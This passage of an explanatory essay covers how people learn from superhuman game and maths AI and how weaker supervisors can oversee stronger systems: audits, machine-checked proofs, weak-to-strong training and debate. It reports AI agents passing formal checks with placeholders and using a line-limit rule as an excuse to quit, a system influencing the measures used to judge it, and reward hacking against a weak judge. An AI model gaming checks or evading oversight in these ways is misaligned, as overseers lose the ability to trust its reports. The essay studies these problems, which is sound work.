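| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which looks too small because the breakdown by concept implies at least 0.3. Even with an error of 0.3, a gain this large would be unlikely to come from chance alone.

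The cause of the gain is harder to establish. The grandmasters had no comparison group, whereas the student network was compared with a group trained on random positions. The grandmasters may have improved simply because they learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it less likely with players who constantly look for non-obvious ideas. A second group that studied ordinary difficult puzzles would have helped to settle the question.

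The scoring is also a problem, because only AlphaZero's own move counted as correct. A grandmaster who found an equally good alternative got no credit, and one who picked up AlphaZero's style without playing better would have scored higher. The study did not measure whether the four grandmasters won more games afterwards. Because the filters kept only concepts that a weaker network could learn, the result is weak evidence of how much of AlphaZero's judgement people could acquire.

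Nobody explained the concepts to the grandmasters in words, and Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious what the examples of a concept have in common. If the players did learn, they learned from the examples. That would still narrow the gap in analysis, since they would judge new positions better. But a player who has learned this way may be unable to explain to anyone else why a move is right.

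### What Go players learned after AlphaGo

Go is a much larger but less controlled test. Ke Jie, then the world's top player, lost 3–0 to a version of AlphaGo in 2017. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes his conclusion that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". Within a couple of years, professionals were studying with similar programs every day.

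*Computers and chess masters* describes a study by Choi and colleagues, who found that players' moves improved after a free program based on deep learning appeared in 2017. The quality of individual moves had been fairly stable until then. It rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

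Other things changed in those years too, so the best evidence that the new programs caused the improvement comes from Go players doing military service in the South Korean army, who had no access to the programs. Shin and colleagues found that these players did not improve significantly, while those with access did. The soldiers may also have had less time to practise, which could account for part of the difference.

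The players may have learned to judge positions better, but some of their improvement surely came from copying the programs' moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched an algorithm's choices much more often since 2017, and suggests that people copy the machine's solutions and pass them on. Copying works best in the opening, where the same positions keep coming up. It would also automatically raise the measured quality of play if a program did the measuring, much as the grandmasters were judged against AlphaZero's own moves.

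But in another study, Shin and colleagues found that players' moves became more novel after the programs arrived, and that more novel moves tended to be better. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* cites the same research for a remarkable increase in opening innovation between 2018 and 2021. Players may have learned to find new moves themselves, or they may have memorized them from a program's analysis before the game. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to compare how players with and without AI training handle positions that neither group could have prepared.

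People have not caught up with the programs. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked Go player still needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo. The programs had also improved, so players may have learned a great deal and still be far behind.

### Tracing how a chess network reaches its move

Chess grandmasters and Go professionals studied the machines' moves. Researchers can also study the calculations that lead to a move, which might give people reasons for the moves as well as examples of them.

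Some of those calculations use ideas that people already have. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that researchers could detect many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, although it had never seen a human game. The later stages of the calculation may be less familiar. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a network with 270 million weights that plays without search. Concepts such as control of the centre could be detected with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but with only 50–65% in the deeper ones, which contribute more to how well the network plays. The deeper layers may still represent these concepts in a form that the test can't detect.

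In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) followed a decision through an entire Leela network. They trained simpler replacements for its layers to break the calculation into separate features, such as "the opponent has a knight here". They then switched off one feature at a time and measured how this changed the probability of a move and the later features. By linking the features that mattered, they mapped how the network reached each move.

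In the position Lin and colleagues describe in most detail, White can give checkmate immediately by capturing with the queen. The network gave that move a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. The map showed that the network had represented both the bishop that makes the checkmate possible and the black rook that seems to guard against it. Lin and colleagues think it rated the checkmate lower because it gave too much weight to defensive considerations around another pawn. Their interventions on the features involved supported this account.

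A person can follow and test this explanation, but it explains a mistake that any club player could have spotted. A good move whose merits nobody can see would be much harder to explain, because people would not know which parts of the map were right. The labels also get less reliable as the ideas get more complicated. The feature that Lin and colleagues label "own pawn" fits its description perfectly. The feature for checkmate threats by the opponent's queen fits its description in 67% of the cases where it is active, and is active in only 10% of the cases that the description covers.

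### Digesting machine proofs

Mathematicians have an advantage over chess players in learning from machines, because a proof already contains the reasons its conclusion is true. Those reasons may still be badly organised or far too long, so mathematicians "digest" a proof by rewriting it so that people can see why it works.

Alon and eight colleagues wrote a version of the unit distance disproof that fits into a few pages and assumes only a graduate course or two in algebraic number theory. Victor Wang, one of the nine, says that this made checking relatively smooth, and that people might have been less willing to work through the details of a longer argument. The short version also includes Sawin's simplification, which uses a single prime.

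Being able to say where an idea will fail is a good sign of understanding it. Sawin tried the construction on a related problem, which asks how few different distances n points can have between them. In the unit distance problem, each suitable prime can at least double the number of differences of length one. In the related problem, a prime of size 101 would help by a factor of only 1 + 1/101, or about 1%, while the loss from using number fields would be about as large as before. Sawin therefore sees a serious obstacle to using the idea there.

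Sawin's follow-up, *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), gives an exponent of 1.014. This is a large improvement on the short proof, which gives arrangements with only about n^(1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸) pairs. The comparison exaggerates the progress because the short proof was written for simplicity, but someone who had only checked the AI's argument could not have made this improvement.

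Thomas Bloom asks whether any given AI proof has taught people something new about the problem. His answer for this one is a "moderated yes". The proof showed that number theory is much more useful for this kind of geometry than people had suspected. But it introduced no new geometric tools, which proving the conjecture would probably have required.

Terence Tao worked out an explanation of the Jacobian counterexample for his blog, What's new, within two days of its discovery. His account builds the map by multiplying simple polynomials and recovers the original up to trivial changes. He preferred the methods of analysis, his own field, to the standard ones from algebraic geometry, and used a chatbot to discuss the problem and check calculations. One step still lacks a satisfying geometric explanation. Understanding the counterexample has also not yet settled the conjecture in two dimensions,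 the nearest remaining case.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was much larger, at 17 million lines of Lean when it came out on November 20, 2026. A version of 76,000 lines followed five days later. Michael Rubinstein checked that version by computer and described it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Someone reading one line every ten seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, would need nearly 24 years for the first version and just over five weeks for the second.

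A shorter formal proof is easier to study, but its length is weak evidence of whether anyone understands it. *Beyond the Library* (2026) presents a Lean version of the unit distance disproof in 14,831 lines, less than half the length of an independent version with roughly 33,000. Both versions assume the same two earlier theorems without proof. Alon and colleagues needed only a few pages for the argument, because human readers can fill in routine steps that must be spelled out for a proof assistant.

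### When results arrive faster than people can absorb them

Nearly all the people who learned from machines in these cases were experts. Schut and colleagues chose world champions because they suspected that only people at the frontier of human knowledge could learn such concepts from examples. The learners also had time, from a few sessions for the grandmasters to several years for the Go professionals. And what they studied, whether a published proof or AlphaZero's network, didn't change while they studied it. By contrast, OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra after about two months, so a researcher who spent a year tracing one model's judgement might be explaining a model that nobody used any more.

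Time could run out first. OpenAI released more than 370 results on one day in October 2026. If digesting each of them took nine specialists a week, the whole set would need

370 × 9 = 3,330 weeks of work

or about 70 years for one person who worked 48 weeks a year. Two hundred mathematicians could do it in about four months, if they had the right specialities and nothing else to do. By then there might be several hundred more. Whenever machines produce results faster than people digest them, the backlog grows, even if every single result is within human reach.

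AI can also help people understand the results faster, as it did for Tao, and people can skip the less interesting ones. Whether a backlog matters depends on what the results are for. An engineer who needs a faster algorithm can use it without knowing why it works. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They argued that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. On their view, most of the work still remains when a proof is correct but nobody understands it yet.

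Tao had been moving towards this position in July. In a talk at the International Congress of Mathematicians, he asked mathematicians to assume that AI would soon succeed at a reasonable fraction of their tasks, and to think about their goals and values in that light (Simons Foundation, *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, 2026). Harris likewise calls human understanding the primary goal of the subject (*Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, 2026). Mathematicians have an interest in saying so, since understanding is the part of the work machines can't do for them. They may still be right, but their interest is a reason to look for arguments that would also persuade an outsider.

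In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) assume that AI is more accurate than people at the core tasks of science. They argue that people still need understanding to notice and correct failures, including the AI's own. They accept that waiting for understanding would delay useful results. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully knowing how it worked, and few patients would have wanted them to wait. So Heidari and Mohseni would let people use a result that works, label it as verified but not yet understood, and give priority to explaining it.

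They consider the objection that scientists have always relied on experts they can't follow. They reply that such an expert at least understands the matter and can answer questions about it, which no person can do if only the machine has the explanation. They expect people to remain able to follow many AI results. They worry more that people will lose the ability to challenge those results, and the skills to work without a particular system.

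Akshay Venkatesh, another Fields medallist, similarly fears that mathematicians who rely on AI will lose direct experience of understanding, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Such a loss might take decades to show. The nine people who digested the unit distance disproof learned number theory before a machine could do it for them. Students who never need to work through such arguments may find the next one much harder to digest.

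## What a gap in judgement would do to supervision

People who have not learned what a machine knows may have to supervise a system that is faster than they are, has better judgement, or both. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) argues that meaningful control requires people to understand how a system reaches its decisions and to have an effective way of intervening. A gap in judgement threatens that understanding, while a gap in speed mainly threatens intervention, because the system may finish before anyone can step in.

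### Remedies for a speed gap

Most work doesn't have to run at a machine's full speed, which eases Wiener's worry that people would react too slowly. A bank can give its staff more time by holding large payments until the next morning or keeping records to examine later. It can also leave each person less to check by using a random sample or hiring more staff.

Suppose a system takes 10,000 actions a day and a person needs five minutes to review each one. Reviewing them all would take about 833 hours of work a day, or about 104 people working eight-hour shifts, which is expensive but possible. One person could review about 1% of the actions. Pausing the system for review is harder when delay does damage, as in defending a computer network during an attack.

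Liu and Xu would divide the work by risk. An AI system could handle data entry alone, propose decisions for people to supervise in moderately risky work, and only support human decisions in high-risk work such as surgery. This reserves people's attention for the actions that matter most. It helps less when the AI system's judgement is better than its supervisor's, because a surgeon with the final say over a robot's plan can improve on it only if they can tell a good plan from a bad one. Someone also has to judge which actions are risky.

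### Auditing 10,000 actions a day

Now suppose that 50 of the 10,000 actions are harmful and that auditors check 100 at random. Each audited action has a 0.5% chance of being harmful. If the auditors recognise harm whenever they see it, their chance of catching at least one harmful action in a day is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^100 ≈ 39%

Using five times as many auditors, or waiting five days, would raise the chance of finding at least one harmful action to 92%. The audit stops very little harm directly, because on average it finds only one harmful action every two days. It is useful mainly as an alarm, because after one discovery people can pause the system and search its records for similar actions. If all 50 harmful actions share a flaw, one discovery may lead to the rest.

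But the auditors may be unable to recognise the flaw. Say the actions are loan approvals, and the 50 harmful loans all go to firms that depend on the same failing supplier. Every file names the supplier, but no auditor sees why that matters. Auditing all 10,000 loans would then catch none of the 50. If r is the chance that an auditor recognises a harmful action on seeing it, the chance of catching at least one in n audits is

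1 − (1 − 0.005r)^n

With r = 0, this is zero for any n.

When r is low but above zero, whether more audits help depends on why the auditors miss harm. If they catch only 10% of the harm they see, and the reason is tiredness, a second look may catch what the first missed, and ten times as many audits bring the chance back to 39%. But if the reason is that they understand only one kind of harm in ten, more audits will find more of that kind and none of the others.

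A clean record is also hard to interpret. If r is 100% and the system takes 50 harmful actions a day, the chance of ten clean days in a row is less than 1%, so managers who see ten could reasonably conclude that it takes fewer. But if r is zero, ten clean days are certain however many harmful actions the system takes, and the auditors' reports would be the same. Managers can estimate r by planting harmful actions in the sample, but only of kinds that somebody already recognises as harmful.

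### Checking is often easier than finding

The main reason for hope is that people can often judge work they could not have done. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 works. Similarly, mathematicians missed the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture for decades but could check it almost immediately once it was found.

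People can also judge by results. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that legislators, with help from staff economists, can see whether a central bank is meeting its inflation target even if they couldn't set interest rates as well as the bank does.

Looking for harm is often the harder kind of task, though. One harmful action is enough to show that a system has a problem, but an auditor has to rule out every way an action could go wrong to show that it is harmless. The system may be much better at that search than the auditor. A second AI system could point out suspected flaws for people to check. Researchers have tested this idea with weaker supervisors.

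Long plans cause a different difficulty. A proof is valid if every step is valid, but a plan made of safe steps can still be dangerous. Suppose an AI system updates a hospital's software in 200 small changes. One lets visiting doctors log in from home, another drops a second password that staff found annoying, and a third moves test results to a shared folder. Each change could be reasonable by itself, but together they let anyone who guesses a doctor's password read patients' results. A supervisor who approved the changes separately might never notice.

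Other harms appear late. If the harm in the audit example took a year to show, the system would have taken 3.65 million actions by then, 18,250 of them harmful. Rost adds that a powerful system's decisions would change the conditions in which people judge it, making it hard to know what would have happened without them. A capable enough system could also foresee which measures people will use and influence them.

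Some aims are hard to state. If a town asks an AI system to improve its schools, test scores may rise while pupils come to dislike reading. Teachers and parents could look at the same results and disagree about whether the schools had improved. Extra time would not help them much, because they have no agreed standard to check the results against.

### What a machine-checked proof certifies

Mathematics largely avoids these difficulties, so machine-checked proof offers the strongest case that people can supervise work they could not do themselves. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's AI formalized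 Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines. A computer can check proofs at that rate, though no person could.

This kind of supervision has worked even on a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the day after its release. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, and dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the proof established exactly that statement, and several proof checkers accepted it. The checkers ran on an exported copy so that any malicious code in the original files could not affect them.

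Nobody yet understands the whole argument, though Rubinstein ran all 175,187 files of the original version through Lean's checker without an error. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with three AI systems, reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a shorter route but does not derive one important bound.

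De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that something people cannot understand or share is not a proof in the full sense. That may be a good definition for mathematicians, who want insight as well as answers, but a supervisor who only needs to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the certificate.

The certificate does depend on the checker. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, writes that AI agents are very good at finding weaknesses in software, including Lean's own proof checker, which turned out to have bugs in August 2026. Lean now comes with four more checkers (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote one of them, along with a proof that it is consistent, under heavy human supervision. Another is the same checker written in a different programming language, because the two languages' own software is very unlikely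 to share a bug. Adding checkers works here because their mistakes are mostly independent, unlike those of auditors who all miss the same flaw.

None of these checkers can verify that someone has proved the right statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, uses Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Someone who writes this in Lean for all "natural numbers" has made a false statement, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

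A mathematician who knows Lean would spot that mistake, but some statements are far longer. Stating the Hodge conjecture took over 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard library. The post also reports that OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its theorems in October, and that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed it did.

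Kallel and El Louadi argue in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) that no program can take over this last check. To compare a formal statement with the question people had in mind, a program would need a formal version of the question, and somebody would have to check that version too. They measured the files for ten results that OpenAI released in August. The proofs were 379 times as large as the statements, so the machine had removed nearly all the reading. But the statements relied on 218 newly written definitions, which readers still had to compare with the usual ones.

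One of those results concerned a conjecture by the mathematician Alain Connes. Its statement was only 223 lines long, and the right specialist could have read it in an afternoon. Four weeks after the release, people were still arguing about whether the formalization expressed what it was supposed to, and Kallel and El Louadi found no public sign that such a specialist had read it and given a verdict. OpenAI's records listed the work as reviewed by an AI agent.

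Kallel and El Louadi expect the shortage of qualified readers to last for years. People could ease it by adding a problem's statement to the standard library and having experts vet it before anyone has a proof, as happened with the Riemann hypothesis. This saves time only when people know in advance which questions they want answered.

### When placeholders pass the check

The failed attempt to formalize the unit distance disproof shows how work can pass every automatic check and still be empty. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that translates research papers into Lean. One agent breaks the argument into small statements, and another compares the main ones with the paper. Others prove the statements or repair mistakes. A program runs seven checks on every change. It allows gaps only where an agent has labelled them, and it doesn't let agents assume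 results.

The system worked well on two papers about Erdős problems, formalizing all seven target theorems for about $1,070 in computing. The unit distance disproof was harder because it needed number theory missing from Lean's library. A dummy record passed the checks in place of a number field, with placeholder values completing the key step.

The later geometric steps needed actual number fields rather than placeholders, so the system got stuck on the same step round after round and never reached the final theorem. The placeholders therefore did not produce a false certificate for the disproof itself. They would have been more dangerous in the final statement, where no later step would have exposed them.

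Subtler versions of the problem came up in the successful runs. Lean's library assigns a sum of 0 to certain infinite series that have no finite sum. One of the formal bounds therefore held even for a series that grew without limit, until the agents added a condition to exclude it. An earlier version of the system let agents abandon a statement if its proof would exceed a set number of lines, and they began using this rule as an excuse to give up.

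*The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) likewise warns that code can compile even if its main theorem is empty. To test for this, the researchers had a GPT-6 Astra agent spend several hours trying to prove something stronger than they thought reachable, or to find a contradiction. It did not prove the stronger result, but it found problems in two published results they had relied on. AI can evidently help with work that a proof checker leaves to people, though someone still has to decide whether its objections are right.

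*(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (2026) recommends locking a set of approved statements before the agents start and running the checks where the agents cannot interfere. The developers of the later, successful formalization in *Beyond the Library* took two theorems on trust and compared them by hand with the original papers.

Similar limits apply outside mathematics. Kallel and El Louadi note that a program can provably meet its specification and still be insecure if the specification leaves out the kind of attack that matters. Park would require AI systems to put the claims behind important decisions in a form that machines can check, but accepts that a valid proof may start from false premises or serve the wrong objective. The requirement would still help, because people could then concentrate on the premises and the objective.

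### Can supervision last?

Narayanan and Kapoor believe that auditing and monitoring can keep people in charge. In passages that the AI Futures Project quotes, they say that audits before and after release can reveal catastrophic failures in advance, and that monitoring lets people step in when a system behaves unexpectedly. They also rely on protections outside the AI system. For example, they think filters and secure browsers work better against fraudulent emails than limits on what an AI system may write.

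The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is close to human level, partly because they buy time to find something better. It accepts that they might work indefinitely if AI never went much further, but it expects AI to go much further. The group compares supervising a hostile superintelligence to defending against a national intelligence service rather than an ordinary hacker. Spy agencies have good computer security, but they also work hard to ensure their own agents are loyal. By the same reasoning, developers need AI systems that do not want to work against them.

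So the disagreement is largely about how capable AI will become. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that most tasks leave little room above human skill, auditors will seldom face harm they cannot recognise. If they are wrong, monitoring that alerts people to unexpected actions will also flag good decisions. A system with better judgement will often do unexpected things because it is right, as AlphaZero did when it moved a bishop in two steps instead of one. Supervisors would then have to choose between losing the benefit of that judgement by stopping every surprising action and effectively giving up supervision by letting such actions through.

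The AI Futures Project's remedy has a similar problem, because supervisors also have to judge whether a system is loyal. Years of good behaviour are reassuring only if the supervisors would have recognised bad behaviour. The project's dividing line, "close-to-human-level", is also too simple. No human mathematician could have produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but people certified it in a day. A system only slightly better than its supervisors at designing schools could be harder to check.

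Rost examines the extreme case, in which officials oversee a single system whose abilities far exceed theirs across most of government. He distinguishes two reasons why they might not understand it. Some systems are opaque because their workings are hidden, a problem that disclosure would solve. For example, COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether offenders will commit more crimes, is a simple statistical model, but its developer kept the workings secret. Other systems might be incomprehensible, so that people could not follow their reasoning even with full access to it.

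Rost's main worry is that the usual checks would fail together. A central bank has to publish its reasoning and answer to the legislature, and politicians can replace its leaders. If one of these checks is weak, the others still work. Suppose each of three independent checks misses 20% of bad decisions. All three would miss only

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

But if each check depends on officials being able to evaluate the decision, and they cannot, all three may miss the same 20%.

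Rost considers six requirements for good government, four of which fail in this case. He thinks better institutions could deal with two of the failures by limiting the system's powers and ensuring that government could carry on without it. The other two concern whether citizens can follow the reasons for decisions and effectively contest those decisions, and he thinks these need new political theory. He assumes that the system tries to do its job, so good intentions would not remove the problem. He also allows that several systems with different aims might check one another.

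An official who has to decide within a week gains little from an explanation that would take ten years to learn, even if, as Deutsch would argue, no reasoning is incomprehensible in Rost's sense.

### Keeping people able to judge

If supervision depends on what people can recognise, training them is part of supervision. Heidari and Mohseni propose a two-part test for handing a research task to AI. First, researchers must remain able to explain, defend and challenge the results, and must keep the skills to do so. Second, people who can be held to account must decide which questions matter and what the findings mean. They argue that until people can confirm independently that an AI system is reliable and has the right aims, they need a check that doesn't rest wholly on AI. Heidari and Mohseni say that confirming both would weaken this reason for keeping human expertise, but others would remain.

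Park, a mathematician, fears that the United States is losing the mathematicians it would need to supervise AI. George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026, and Harvard cut its doctoral intake by more than half. Mathematicians take years to train, so a country that waited until it needed more would be too late. Park also wants public institutions where experts can test leading AI systems with their own access to models and data. However, more experts would help only with flaws they can recognise.

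It would therefore be useful to know how well supervisors understand a system before relying on their supervision. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that writing a good safety document used to be evidence that its writers understood the system. Now an AI system can produce a coherent document that nobody involved understands.

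Barrett and colleagues propose that whoever approves an AI system should state in writing that they understand it well enough, and that this claim should then be tested. The person would have to explain the case for the system's safety, reason from it, predict what would happen in new situations, challenge the case, and revise it when the evidence changed. They would also list what they do not understand and say whether those gaps matter. Barrett and colleagues designed such tests for a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write its code, but they have not yet tried them on real decision-makers. If an official kept failing to predict what a system would do, that would be a good reason to trust its clean audits less and to give it less authority.

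## Experiments in which weaker supervisors judge stronger systems

Barrett and colleagues' tests would show how well one official understands one system. Other researchers, in a field called scalable oversight, look for ways to supervise a system that nobody fully understands. To imitate a future in which AI systems have better judgement than their supervisors, they pair a weak judge with a stronger system. The judge may be a small language model or a person who knows little about the subject. The researchers ask questions whose answers they know and the judge may not, so they can count how often the judge is right.

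### Training a strong model on a weaker model's answers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced a method in which the weak supervisor supplies the training data. They train a small model on questions with correct answers. It then answers new questions, making some mistakes, and a larger model (the student) trains on those answers as if they were all correct. Another copy of the larger model trains on the true answers, which gives a ceiling. The result is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

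share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 percentage points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or 50%. A student that copied every one of its supervisor's mistakes would recover nothing. Burns and colleagues found that students usually did better than their supervisors. When trained with a method that reinforced its own confident answers, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks, although its supervisor was only about as good as GPT-2.

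A student can outdo its supervisor by drawing on what it already knows. Suppose someone with poor Italian labels Italian film reviews as good or bad and gets a fifth of them wrong. A fluent reader who sees the labels can work out that they indicate whether the critic liked the film, and then sort the reviews more accurately than the labeler did. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes this process as drawing out latent knowledge.

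*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves a related result for tasks where the model predicts a quantity. Under certain assumptions,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between them

so the student gains at least as much as it departs from its supervisor. The same work finds that the supervisor still has to be fairly good, and that a student that trains for too long starts to learn the supervisor's mistakes.

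The method should work best when those mistakes are irregular. If the person with poor Italian labels every sarcastic review as praise, the error is consistent, and the fluent reader may learn to repeat it. Researchers also need the true answers to calculate the share recovered, so they can't measure it on questions that nobody can answer.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems should argue for opposite answers while a person judges. They hoped a judge could settle a dispute without being able to answer the question alone. Suppose two systems disagree about the total of a million receipts. The judge asks each for the totals of the first and second halves. The systems must disagree about at least one half, so the judge picks a disputed half and asks them to split it again. After about 20 rounds they disagree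 about a single receipt, and the judge reads it.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) recounts a proof by Irving and colleagues that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited computing time can settle any question in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. But real debaters make mistakes, and a dispute over how to improve a town's schools is harder to break into checkable parts than a pile of receipts.

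In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with human judges. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical developments that few people know well. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, and people who think such aircraft never existed tend to pick the false statement. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, one arguing for each statement, in three turns of about 100 words. Judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. Other judges questioned a single copy that acted as an adviser and argued for the false statement half the time.

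| What the judges did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, then voted in groups, with confident votes counting more | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The second row is the main result. The improvement is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but it probably overstates the benefit. Guessing would give 50%, and the other groups of individual judges all started at about that level, so this group may have had an unlucky start. Of its 92 people, 38 answered correctly at first and 53 did later, and 53 is within the range that guessing could produce.

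The evidence is stronger when Carro and colleagues add people who read a debate before discussing it in groups. In that larger pool, 61.3% were right after reading the debate. Judgements made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but only 27.6% of judgements reached that level. Debate apparently helped people, but about four in ten still chose the false statement.

Language models gained less as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of these models knew the majority of the answers before the debates, so they had less to learn and more correct answers that they could be misled into changing.

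Carro and colleagues also had panels of seven models discuss a debate after reading it. They had told some of the models something false about the topic in advance. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, models in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. As with Lean's proof checkers, extra judges help more when they don't all make the same mistakes.

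### When a critic helps the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated when debate works. A strong model solved a programming problem or an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle and defended its solution. The same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem, then judged whether the solution was right. In the comparison group, the strong model defended its solution without a critic. The gains below are on a score that averages how well the judge handles right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

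| Strong model and judge | Task | Strong model solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 7.3 to 14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points (could be chance) |
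| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points (could be chance) |

The two pairs with the widest gap in solving ability gained as much as any other pair. The first three pairs differed from the other two in that the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. Elasky and colleagues reviewed a sample of correct verdicts for signs of such checking. gpt-oss-20B worked through the solution itself in 82% of them when it had no critic, but in 31% when it had one. In the rest of the verdicts with a critic, it mostly summarised what the critic had said. Judges in the first three pairs still checked in at least 91% of verdicts when they had a critic.

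The judge therefore still had to do the checking, but debate showed the judge where to look, for example by giving an input on which a program would fail. A loan auditor who had never thought about suppliers might be able to check a critic's warning about one. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. As Elasky and colleagues say, five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The pairs also differed in general ability.

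These conditions may help explain some conflicting early results. According to Elasky and colleagues, Akbir Khan and others found in 2024 that debate helped judges answer questions about a passage that only the debaters could read, but the advantage shrank when the judges could read it too. That year, Zachary Kenton and others tested weak model judges on mathematics, code and logic problems where the judges could see the same information as the debaters, and found smaller gains. Much of the early success may have come from debaters quoting the right lines of the hidden passage.

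The early trials also compared debate with a weak baseline. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that this baseline was a single adviser that had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believed such an adviser would score 50%. If the adviser could choose its own answer and was right 90% of the time, the same judge would score 90%. Carro and colleagues used an adviser that couldn't choose its answer, so their table doesn't show that debate beats asking a good model.

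*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people could consult a model that gave its own honest answer. Those who also had help from an oversight method did no better overall. The researchers knew of no published trial in which human judges had done better with such a method than by consulting a leading model that chose its own answers. Elasky and colleagues compared debate with consulting a model of this kind, and debate did better in three of five pairs, but their judges were also models.

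### When training rewards whatever convinces the judge

The judge's verdicts did not change the strong system in these trials, but they do in training. If a judge wrongly approves certain answers, training makes those answers more common.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses one model's verdicts to train another. The researchers had a Gemini 2.5 Flash model solve competition-style mathematics problems, and a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, vote eight times on whether each answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of favourable votes, so six out of eight gave a reward of 0.75. The researchers kept an answer key but did not use it for training.

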